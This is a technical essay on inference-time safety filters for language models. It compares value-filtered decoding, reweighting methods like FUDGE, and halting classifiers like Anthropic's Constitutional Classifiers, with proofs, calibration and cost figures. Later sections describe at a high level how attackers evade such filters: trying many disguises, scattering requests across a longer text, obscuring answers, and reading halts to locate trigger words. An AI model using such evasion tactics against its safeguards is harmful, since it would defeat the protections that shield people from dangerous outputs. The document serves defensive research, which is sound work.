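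## Value-filtered decoding: intervening only when the score is low

Anthropic suggested feeding classifier signals into sampling but did not specify how. One way is to apply a halting filter's threshold to each candidate token before adding it to the text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) does this with an estimate of the value function, here the probability that the base model will finish the answer safely. Einbinder presented it as a poster in July 2026 at the WiML Symposium, an affinity event at the machine-learning conference ICML.

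Reweighting changes even answers that would have been safe without it, and any change can make an answer less helpful or less coherent. Value-filtered decoding is meant to leave the base model alone unless its answer is likely to become unsafe.

### Rejecting a token and drawing again

The method generates each token as follows:

1. The base model draws one token in the usual way.
2. The scorer reads the prompt and the prefix with the new token added, and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe.
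3. If the estimate is at least a threshold $c$, the software keeps the token and moves on.
4. If the estimate is below $c$, the software rejects the token, draws 39 more from the same probabilities, and keeps the first one that passes.
5. If all 40 candidates fail, the software keeps the one with the highest estimate.

Leaving aside the last step, this is the same as setting the probability of every failing token to zero and rescaling the rest:

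$$\pi_c(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\,\mathbf{1}[V(x_{1:t}) \ge c]}{\sum_z P(z \mid x_{1:t-1})\,\mathbf{1}[V(x_{1:t-1}, z) \ge c]}$$

Among distributions that avoid the failing tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The table shows the result for the three earlier candidates, whose values were 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
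| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Controlled decoding, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Value filter, $c = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Value filter, $c = 0.1$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Halting below 0.5 | 0.60, then the answer ends | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Controlled decoding changes all three probabilities. The value filter either removes a token or keeps it, so B stays three times as likely as C even though C is slightly safer. With the lower threshold, the filter changes none of the probabilities.

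Reweighting gives the user a complete answer, but its wording can depart from the base model's at any point, even if nothing was wrong. Halting gives the user the base model's words until the answer breaks off. The value filter gives the user the base model's words up to the first rejected token and then a different continuation, with no sign that the software intervened.

In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base and filtered responses open with the same disclaimer and offer to provide "some". The base model continues with "advice" for people fascinated by heists and starts explaining how to plan one, while the filtered version continues with "tips" for people interested in appraising or collecting jewellery.

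### A limit on unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's answer would have been safe but its value falls below $c$ at some token along the way. If $p(X)$ is the probability that the base model answers prompt $X$ safely, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

$$P(V_t < c \text{ at some } t \mid \text{safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p(X)}{p(X)} \,\Big|\, \text{safe}\right]$$

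The expectation is over the prompts that led to safe answers, and it equals the ratio of unsafe to safe answers.

A counting argument gives the same limit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are safe and $c$ is 0.1. Among answers whose value falls below 0.1, fewer than one in ten will end safely on average, by the definition of the value at the moment it first does so. There are only 100 unsafe answers in total, so at most about 11 of the answers in this group can be safe. The filter therefore disturbs at most about 1.2% of the 900 safe answers. With $c = 0.5$ the limit is 11%, and with $c = 0.9$ it is 100%.

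The formal proof tracks how much more probable the prefix is among the base model's unsafe answers than among its safe ones. This likelihood ratio is the inverse of GeDi's $R$, with the base model's answers in place of a training corpus. Among safe answers the ratio is a martingale, which means that its expected level after the next token always equals its current level. It starts at 1 and is never negative, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching $k$ is at most $1/k$. A low value corresponds to a high ratio, so this limits the chance that a safe answer's value ever falls below a given threshold. The limit covers the whole answer, so extra tokens can't push the risk of a false alarm above it.

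The proof assumes that the scorer returns the exact value for this base model, that every finished answer is either safe or unsafe, and that the base model has some chance of producing either kind of answer to every prompt.

With exact values, filtering can't lower the average safety of the answers, since it only removes the tokens with the lowest values. A finished answer has a value of 1 or 0, so any threshold above zero rules out every unsafe ending. A prefix that has passed also has at least one next token that passes, because its value is the average of the values one token later. Even a tiny threshold would therefore make nearly every answer safe while disturbing almost no safe ones. But the passing token may be rare. If it has a probability of 2%, 40 draws will all miss it 45% of the time. Still, if raising the threshold makes answers much safer in practice, that is mostly a sign that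 the scorer is inexact.

### When the estimate is wrong

A trained scorer's current estimate need not equal the average of its estimates after the next token, so the fair-game argument no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues instead use conformal calibration to set the threshold from data. They collect safe answers from the base model, record the lowest estimate each one reaches, and choose the highest threshold that would have triggered an intervention in at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of them, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold may trigger an intervention in at most 42 of them.

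The probability of disturbing a new safe answer is then at most $\alpha$, however bad the scorer is. This holds only if the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, which in practice means the same base model and the same mix of prompts. The limit is an average over prompts, so safe answers about drugs could lose a token half the time, as long as safe answers about other subjects rarely do.

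Calibration restores the limit on unnecessary interventions, but not the result that filtering can't make answers less safe. It also doesn't limit how many unsafe answers get through. A scorer that returned random numbers would pass calibration without making answers any safer. A poor scorer needs a low threshold to stay within $\alpha$, so the filter rarely intervenes.

Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a threshold is less sensitive to errors than reweighting. Suppose the estimates for A, B and C can each be wrong by up to 0.1. With $c = 0.5$, the filter still rejects A and accepts B and C, so its probabilities don't change. Under controlled decoding, these errors can move up to 10% of the probability between tokens at $\lambda = 2$ and up to 46% at $\lambda = 10$. But the filter is much more sensitive to errors near the threshold. With $c = 0.75$, an estimate of 0.7 for B instead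 of 0.8 removes B, and 75% of the probability moves to C.

### Training and testing the scorer

The experiments used three base models with 8 billion parameters or fewer (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and three prompt datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). The scorer is a three-layer network that takes the base model's internal state as input. To train it, Einbinder and colleagues sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B label each finished answer as safe or unsafe. They then gave every token the label of its answer, as in FUDGE's training.

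Because unsafe answers are rare, the training loss gives them more than twice the weight of safe ones. That alone would lower the score of a prefix that leads to a safe answer 86% of the time to 0.72. The scores were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so the original guarantee would not have held without calibration.

The scorer was much better at ranking. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, it scored the safe one higher about 95% of the time, and it did about as well from the first quarter of the answers as from the last. This suggests much of the score comes from the prompt. The test doesn't measure how well the scorer tells apart candidate tokens that follow the same prompt and prefix, which is what the filter has to do.

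### How much safer the answers became

The table shows the results on HH-RLHF with 40 candidates. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether the answers were harmless and helpful. The standard errors are up to 2.7 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness.

| $\alpha$ | Harmless | Helpful | Answers unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | – | 100% | – |
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
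| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

The share of safe answers that the filter disturbed closely matched $\alpha$, so calibration worked. But with the strictest limit, 5%, the answers were no safer than without a filter. The same was true on BeaverTails, where 86.5% were harmless with the filter and 86% without it. To raise the harmless share from 84% to 93.5% on HH-RLHF, the filter had to disturb nearly half the safe answers. Since about 86% of the base model's answers were safe, roughly seven in ten of the answers the filter changed were already safe.

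At 5%, the filter seems to have changed most of the unsafe answers, but the new continuation was usually unsafe too. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter changed about 168. At most about 43 of those were safe, so it must have changed around 125 of the roughly 140 unsafe ones. These figures are approximate and come from different samples of prompts. With a low threshold, the filter acts only once the estimate is already very poor, and it then accepts any token that passes, even barely.

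HenDav's *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, the documentation for a downloadable scorer, gives similar advice. It warns that the threshold set by conformal calibration "barely intervenes" and leaves the rate of unsafe answers nearly unchanged, and it recommends a different setting for steering.

Decoding was only moderately slower, because the software draws extra candidates only after a rejection. It rarely fell back to the best rejected token in most settings, but the fallback rate reached 68% on HH-RLHF at $\alpha = 0.85$.

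### Comparison with reweighting

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS, using the same scorer for all four. ARGS adds a multiple of the score to each candidate's probability and picks the one with the highest total. CARDS accepts or rejects tokens at random, favoring those with higher scores, and raises its target score over the course of the answer. At similar levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest in meaning to the base model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar to the others' or better, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it had no advantage.

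The other methods changed every answer, but this comparison favours the filter because the filter keeps the base model's draw whenever that draw passes. Controlled decoding makes a new random draw at every step, so its wording differs even when it has barely altered the probabilities.

Einbinder and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the scores. The filter's answers were safer than controlled decoding's in 14 of 15 comparisons. But they ran controlled decoding at $\lambda = 0.2$, which can change the relative probability of two tokens by at most 22%, so the scores had little influence on it even without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter was safer but more sensitive to noise. Noise as large as the scores' natural variation lowered its harmless share from 93.5% to 85%, while controlled decoding's rose from 79.5% to 82.5%.

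Llama 3.1 8B labelled the training, calibration and test answers, so all these safety figures depend on one judge. Its labels matched those of Einbinder and colleagues on 91.4% of 280 examples, and a scorer trained on the model's labels may learn its mistakes. Its instructions also count a safe alternative to a harmful request as unhelpful. The jewellery tips would therefore count as unhelpful, so some of the drop in helpfulness comes from the filter working as intended.

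Sometimes the filter made a safe answer unsafe. Asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history. The filter rejected a word in the middle of this refusal, and the model then described what the device consists of. A halting filter that made the same mistake would have cut off the refusal, which does less harm.

### A guarantee about unsafe answers instead

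InferenceGuard, presented by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aims to limit unsafe answers rather than unnecessary interventions. A trained cost model assigns each token a cost for any harm, and an answer counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget, which was 10 in the experiments. The software tracks the remaining budget as the answer grows, and the theory assigns an infinite penalty to any answer that uses it up. If an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, it must therefore stay within the budget with probability 1 ("almost surely"), because even a small chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. This guarantee doesn't extend to the software, which only approximates the optimal policy by sampling blocks of text and choosing among them with the cost model or a trained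 critic. In tests, InferenceGuard kept within the budget 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and all answers from the safety-trained Beaver-7B.

The two guarantees also define "safe" differently. For Ji and colleagues, an answer is safe if the cost model assigns it a low cost. The same model measured their results, so any harm it fails to detect goes uncounted in both the guarantee and the results. For Einbinder and colleagues, an answer is safe if Llama 3.1 8B would classify the finished text as safe. Ji and colleagues set no limit on how many safe answers their search changes, and Einbinder and colleagues set none on how many unsafe answers remain. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, and Einbinder and colleagues' calibration covers them only if the attackers' prompts resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

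## What changes when a score stops a text instead of steering it

Value-filtered decoding compares each score to a threshold, like a halting filter, but then lets the answer continue, like a steering method. The table compares it with the main systems of both kinds.

| System | Training target | Labels | Whose completions define the score | Action | Scores per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
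| GeDi | Next token, plus the class of the finished text | Whole text | The training corpus | Reweighting | The whole vocabulary, from two passes |
| FUDGE | Outcome | Whole text | The base model, or people | Reweighting | 200 |
| Controlled decoding | Outcome (final reward) | Reward for the whole answer | The base model | Reweighting or blockwise selection | Every candidate, or one per block |
| Anthropic's 2025 output classifier | Outcome, then its running maximum | Whole answer | The training collection | Halting | 1 |
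| Streaming Content Monitor | Mostly content | Words and whole answer | The training collection | Halting after four flagged tokens | 1 |
| Anthropic's 2026 probe | Outcome, weighted towards high scores | Whole exchange | The training collection | Calling a larger classifier, which can lead to halting | 1 |
| Value-filtered decoding | Outcome | Whole answer | The base model | Rejecting a token and drawing again | 1 to 40 |

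FUDGE steers text and Anthropic's 2025 classifier halts it, but both learned from whole-text labels copied to every prefix. What the software does with the score determines which errors matter and how much computation the scoring takes.

### What an exact score would guarantee

Let $h_t$ be the probability that the base model will end with a harmful text if it continues from the first $t$ tokens. The starting score, $h_0$, depends only on the prompt. If $P$ is the base model's probability for the next token $z$, then

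$$\mathbb{E}[h_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}] = \sum_z P(z \mid x_{1:t})\,h(x_{1:t}, z) = h_t$$

The expected next score equals the current score, so $h_t$ is a martingale. This is the Bellman identity that Mudgal and colleagues use to train CD-Q, with a reward of 1 for a harmful ending and 0 for a clean one. A single token can change the score a lot, but if we expected the score to rise on average, the current score would be too low.

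Suppose a filter halts the answer at the first token where the harm probability $h_t$ reaches a threshold $c$. Each halted prefix has a harm probability of at least $c$, so at least a fraction $c$ of the halted answers would have been harmful if completed.

The martingale property also limits how many answers the filter halts. Let $\tau$ be the token at which it halts, or the last token if it never does, and freeze the score from then on. Before $\tau$, each new token changes the score by zero on average, and afterwards by exactly zero. The average of the frozen scores is therefore still $h_0$. This is the optional stopping theorem, usually credited to the mathematician Joseph Doob, for texts with a maximum length. Halted answers contribute at least $c$ each to that average and the others contribute at least zero, so

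$$h_0 = \mathbb{E}[h_\tau] \ge c\,P(\text{halt}), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad P(\text{halt}) \le \frac{h_0}{c}$$

The second formula is a maximal inequality, meaning it limits the chance that the highest score in a run reaches $c$. Einbinder and colleagues cite Jean Ville's 1939 thesis for the general result and apply it only to safe answers in their own guarantee.

If one answer in a thousand would turn out harmful and $c$ is 0.5, the filter halts at most 0.2% of answers, and at least half of those would have been harmful. The 0.2% limit doesn't depend on the length of the answers.

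An exact score also reaches 1 by the end of every harmful text, so the filter always catches it, though possibly late.

### One threshold, three candidates

The candidates A, B and C from the FUDGE example have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and harm scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The starting score is the weighted average, 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the filter halts after A and lets B and C pass. In 100 runs, we would expect:

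| First token | Would end harmful | Would end clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (halted) | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The filter halts 60% of the runs, and 80% of those would have ended harmful. It catches 48 of the 55 harmful runs (87%) but also halts 12 of the 45 clean ones (27%). Under the inequality, it could halt up to 0.55/0.7, or 79%, of runs. It halts fewer because the score jumps from 0.55 to 0.8 without landing on 0.7.

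These figures assume that the filter checks only the first token. If it keeps checking, it eventually halts the 7 harmful runs that began with B or C, though perhaps only at their last token. It may also halt more clean runs, but the inequality, applied separately to B and C, allows at most 10 further halts in total, so at most 3 of them can be clean. The filter would then halt 67 to 70 runs and lose 27% to 33% of the clean ones.

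The threshold has to be higher than the starting score. With $c = 0.5$, this filter would halt all 100 runs before the first token, which amounts to refusing the prompt. The same problem could arise with FineHarm, the data that Li and colleagues used for their Streaming Content Monitor, in which 12,677 of the 18,768 answers to harmful prompts are harmful. An exact outcome score would therefore average about 0.68 on those prompts before the answer began. Li and colleagues set the monitor's token threshold at 0.6 for one model size and 0.7 for the other two. The word labels make such thresholds workable because they train the score to describe the text already written more than its likely ending.

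### What reweighting does with the same scores

Reweighting never cuts an answer off, but it changes the probabilities in every run. FUDGE's rule lowers A's probability from 0.60 to 0.27, so at least a third of the runs must get a different first token. If the base model then continues alone, we can compare the results with those of the filter that checks only the first token:

| Expected in 100 runs | Complete and clean | Complete and harmful | Cut off |
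|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 55 | 0 |
| Reweighting | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Halting at 0.7 | 33 | 7 | 60 |

Halting leaves fewer harmful answers than the base model produced by itself, but also fewer clean ones. It can only remove answers, whereas reweighting replaces some harmful answers with clean ones.

Which result is better depends on how bad a harmful answer is. If each clean answer counts as 1, each harmful answer as $-w$, and each cut-off answer as 0, reweighting scores $66 - 34w$ and halting scores $33 - 7w$, so halting is better when $w$ is above about 1.2. The value of $w$ may well be lower than that for mild rudeness, but it is far higher for instructions on making a nerve agent.

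This comparison favours halting because it applies steering to only one token. If the software also reweighted every later token with exact scores, no harmful answers would remain, and no user would need to lose an answer. In practice the scores are inexact. Also, for some requests the only good answer is a refusal, so the user loses little when the software halts.

Halting also has the advantage that the filter never changes the text it scores. Every token comes from the base model until the filter halts, so a scorer trained on that model's answers is applied to the kind of text it was trained on. Steering changes the distribution of the text. In the example, reweighting raises the expected chance of a clean ending from 0.45 to 0.66 in one step, so the score is no longer a martingale in the steered text. The derivation above would not hold for a filter placed behind a steering method unless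 its scorer were retrained on steered answers.

### When the score is wrong

A scorer can rank prefixes perfectly and still make the threshold meaningless. Suppose half of its training answers are harmful but only one in a thousand real answers is. On the training data, a score of 0.7 means that the prefix is 7/3 times as common among harmful answers as among harmless ones. In real use, the odds of harm are then

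$$\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.0023$$

Only about 0.2% of the answers with that prefix would end up harmful, instead of 70%. To correspond to a 70% chance of harm in real use, the threshold would have to be about 0.9996 on the scorer's own scale. The mix of labels affects reweighting much less because, as with GeDi, it never changes the order of the candidates.

Correcting the scale isn't always enough, because a score can be right on average at every position and still fail as a halting rule. This can happen with a scorer that judges each token without remembering earlier ones. If half of all answers are harmful, and suspicious words fill 90% of the positions in harmful answers and 10% in harmless ones, the correct score for a suspicious word is 0.9, since nine in ten answers with such a word at that position are harmful.

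If a filter halts a ten-token answer at the first score of 0.9, it stops practically every harmful answer, but also 65% of the harmless ones, because each of those has ten chances to contain a suspicious word. Only 61% of the halted answers would have ended harmful, although every score of 0.9 was correct for its position. A scorer that combined the evidence from all the tokens would take into account the nine innocuous words around a single suspicious one, and its guarantee of 90% would hold.

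A standard calibration test, which groups prefixes by score and counts how many lead to harmful answers, can't validate a filter that halts generation. A better test would take only the prefixes where the filter first crosses its threshold, let the base model finish those answers, and count the harmful ones. The timing test in *Constitutional Classifiers* measured only how late the filter halted, not how many halts were unnecessary.

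Random errors do the most damage when the software picks out extreme scores. A halting filter acts on the highest score over time, so a long answer creates many chances for a false alarm. Steering tends to choose the best-scoring of many candidates at each step, and the scorer has often overestimated that candidate's safety. Averaging the last 16 scores, as Anthropic's 2026 probe does in training, helps reduce false alarms. It would not help with the overestimates in steering, because competing candidates share all but the newest of those scores, so averaging would not change their ranking.

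### A new model behind the same scorer

Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer could steer a base model it had not been trained for. A halting threshold does not transfer as easily. Suppose a developer replaces the base model with one that generates A, B and C as often as before, but whose finished texts are harmful half as often after each. The true harm scores fall to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05, but the scorer still returns 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

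The filter still halts 60% of the runs, but only 40% of those would have ended harmfully, and it now halts half of the clean runs instead of 27%. The outdated scores are off by a factor of two but still in the right order. Reweighting with them reduces harmful endings from 27.5% to 17%, the same proportional reduction as before.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the older pair of classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. The paper treats the comparison as fair because earlier results suggested that the system's robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That is plausible for a score that mostly reflects the text so far, but less so for a true forecast, which depends on what the guarded model tends to write next.

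The 2026 probe depends more directly on the guarded model. Another model's activations would have a different structure, so a developer would normally have to train a new probe for each model.

### Users who look for mistakes

An exact score would protect against hostile users too, because its two guarantees hold for each prompt separately, including one written to defeat the filter. A trained scorer doesn't offer this protection, because it is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and an attacker can search for text that doesn't.

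Suppose one disguise in 10,000 keeps the score of a harmful answer below the threshold. In ordinary use, such rare failures would barely affect any average. But someone who tries 10,000 disguises at random has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it for every later question. By comparison, red teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final 2026 system.

When a halting filter cuts off an answer, it also reveals to an attacker that the score crossed the threshold and roughly which words caused it. Reweighting produces a complete answer with no visible sign of the score.

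Many disguises used to evade the filter also make the guarded model less capable. Anthropic tested two attacks that scattered a request across a longer text and obscured the answer. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without the disguises, 32.3% with one of them and 49% with the other. Attackers can choose the disguise that reduces accuracy least, so the range matters more than the average.

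*Constitutional Classifiers* also estimates how much a partly successful attack would help with a process of many steps. In its simple model, an attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a partial one. The paper assumes, based on its most successful red teamer, that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and partial detail for the rest, which gives a 77% chance per step. The chance of completing every step then falls from 60% with an unprotected model to 7% for a ten-step process, and from 21% to about 0.04% for thirty steps.

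The model treats the steps as independent and gives the attacker one try at each. The paper notes that a real user could recover from some errors by asking follow-up questions, so the figures probably overstate the protection. Still, the calculation shows why a filter against weapons instructions can be useful without stopping every answer. It also shows that success should be measured by whether one person can obtain the whole process, which an average over answers does not capture.

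The early detoxification tests measured averages, and nobody was trying to defeat the scorer. Their prompts came from existing web pages and comments. PPLM's trigger strings came closest to an attack, but they targeted the language model, and nobody rewrote them after seeing how PPLM's classifier responded. The tests therefore show that prefix scorers reduce toxicity on fixed prompts, but they are poor evidence of how well such a scorer works against someone paid to find its errors.

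### What the scores cost

Steering requires a score for each candidate next token, whereas halting requires one only for the token the model wrote. For an answer of 607 tokens, the average in Anthropic's traffic sample, steering with FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates per token takes 121,400 scores. A halting filter takes 607, or fewer if it scores the answer in batches, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

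The amount of computation also depends on how the scores are produced and how much text the base model has to write. GeDi scores the entire vocabulary with only two passes of its guide. Blockwise selection needs even fewer scores than halting, but it moves most of the computation to the base model, which also has to write every block that the software discards.

A halting filter can also waste computation. Li and colleagues object that rerunning an ordinary classifier after every token encodes the same text repeatedly. For a 607-token answer, the classifier would process about 184,500 tokens, compared with 607 for a scorer that stores its computations for the prefix.

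Probes like Anthropic's need the least computation of any scorer, because they read activations the guarded model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

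A probe can save computation by reusing the base model's activations when it is deciding whether to halt a text, but mostly not when it is reweighting candidate tokens. The activations for a token exist only after the base model has processed it. To score 200 candidates with a probe, the base model would have to process all 200, and the work on 199 of them would be wasted because only one is kept. Value-filtered decoding, whose scorer also reads the base model's internal state, avoids most of this waste. If the first candidate is accepted, the software can reuse the computation from scoring it to predict the next token.

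A halting filter can also run its best scorer only on suspicious cases. In Anthropic's first two-stage system, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger one, yet the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the system's compute. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of that compute. The final system's overhead was 3.5% of the older two-classifier design's, while the exchange classifier alone had an overhead of 150% of that design's. If the older design added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the final system adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's own figure of about 1%.

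A steering method can't choose the next token until the scores are ready, so a slow scorer delays every token. A filter can run alongside the base model and fall a few tokens behind, but the user may then see those tokens before the filter stops the answer.

### Descent or coincidence

Citations show how some of these methods are related. Mudgal and colleagues name FUDGE as a source, adopt its training method under the name CD-FUDGE, and credit it with the same token-by-token use of the score. Einbinder and colleagues cite PPLM, GeDi, DExperts, FUDGE and controlled decoding, and define their method, value-filtered decoding, by how it differs from controlled decoding's rule. Their method therefore descends from the steering methods, although it uses a threshold as a filter does.

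No such trail leads to the halting filters. The table shows which papers cite which earlier work.

| Paper | FUDGE | GeDi | Controlled decoding | An Anthropic classifier paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | No | No | No | – |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Einbinder and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

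The method section of *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the loss that matches FUDGE's but doesn't name any of the three steering methods. It justifies scoring every token by the need to stream answers and store computation between tokens. For the added next-token term, it cites the 2018 paper by Radford and colleagues that introduced the first GPT model. That paper appeared two years before GeDi, so the resemblance to GeDi's mixed loss could have arisen independently.

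The related-work section of *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't mention them either. It discusses systems that send difficult cases to a second classifier, and classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The paper describes its weighted loss as closely related to the softmax probes that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2025.

Li and colleagues approach the problem from content moderation. They cite research on marking toxic words within human-written posts, and earlier tools that ran ordinary classifiers on unfinished answers. They also cite *Constitutional Classifiers*, but group it with tools that typically need the complete output, even though its output classifier scores every token. They evidently did not regard that classifier as a model for their own, so the citation is weak evidence that their work descends from it.

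Missing citations can't prove that the Anthropic researchers worked independently. They may have known FUDGE and thought it irrelevant to a paper about jailbreaks, or have picked up the idea from colleagues without knowing its origin. But the shared loss is also easy to invent. For a developer who has one label per text and wants a score at every token, one of the simplest options is to copy the label to every position and use the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction. Independent invention has happened before in this field, when *Value Augmented Sampling* arrived at nearly the same method as Mudgal and colleagues.

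Another possibility is that both groups adapted the idea from the value functions of reinforcement learning, one for steering text and the other for halting it. Mudgal and colleagues cite Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject for the Bellman identity, and *Constitutional Classifiers* calls its scoring layer a "value head", a term from the same field.

The published record suggests that the Anthropic researchers developed their approach independently, perhaps from that shared background, rather than deriving it directly from FUDGE. Early code or an account by one of the researchers could still change that conclusion.
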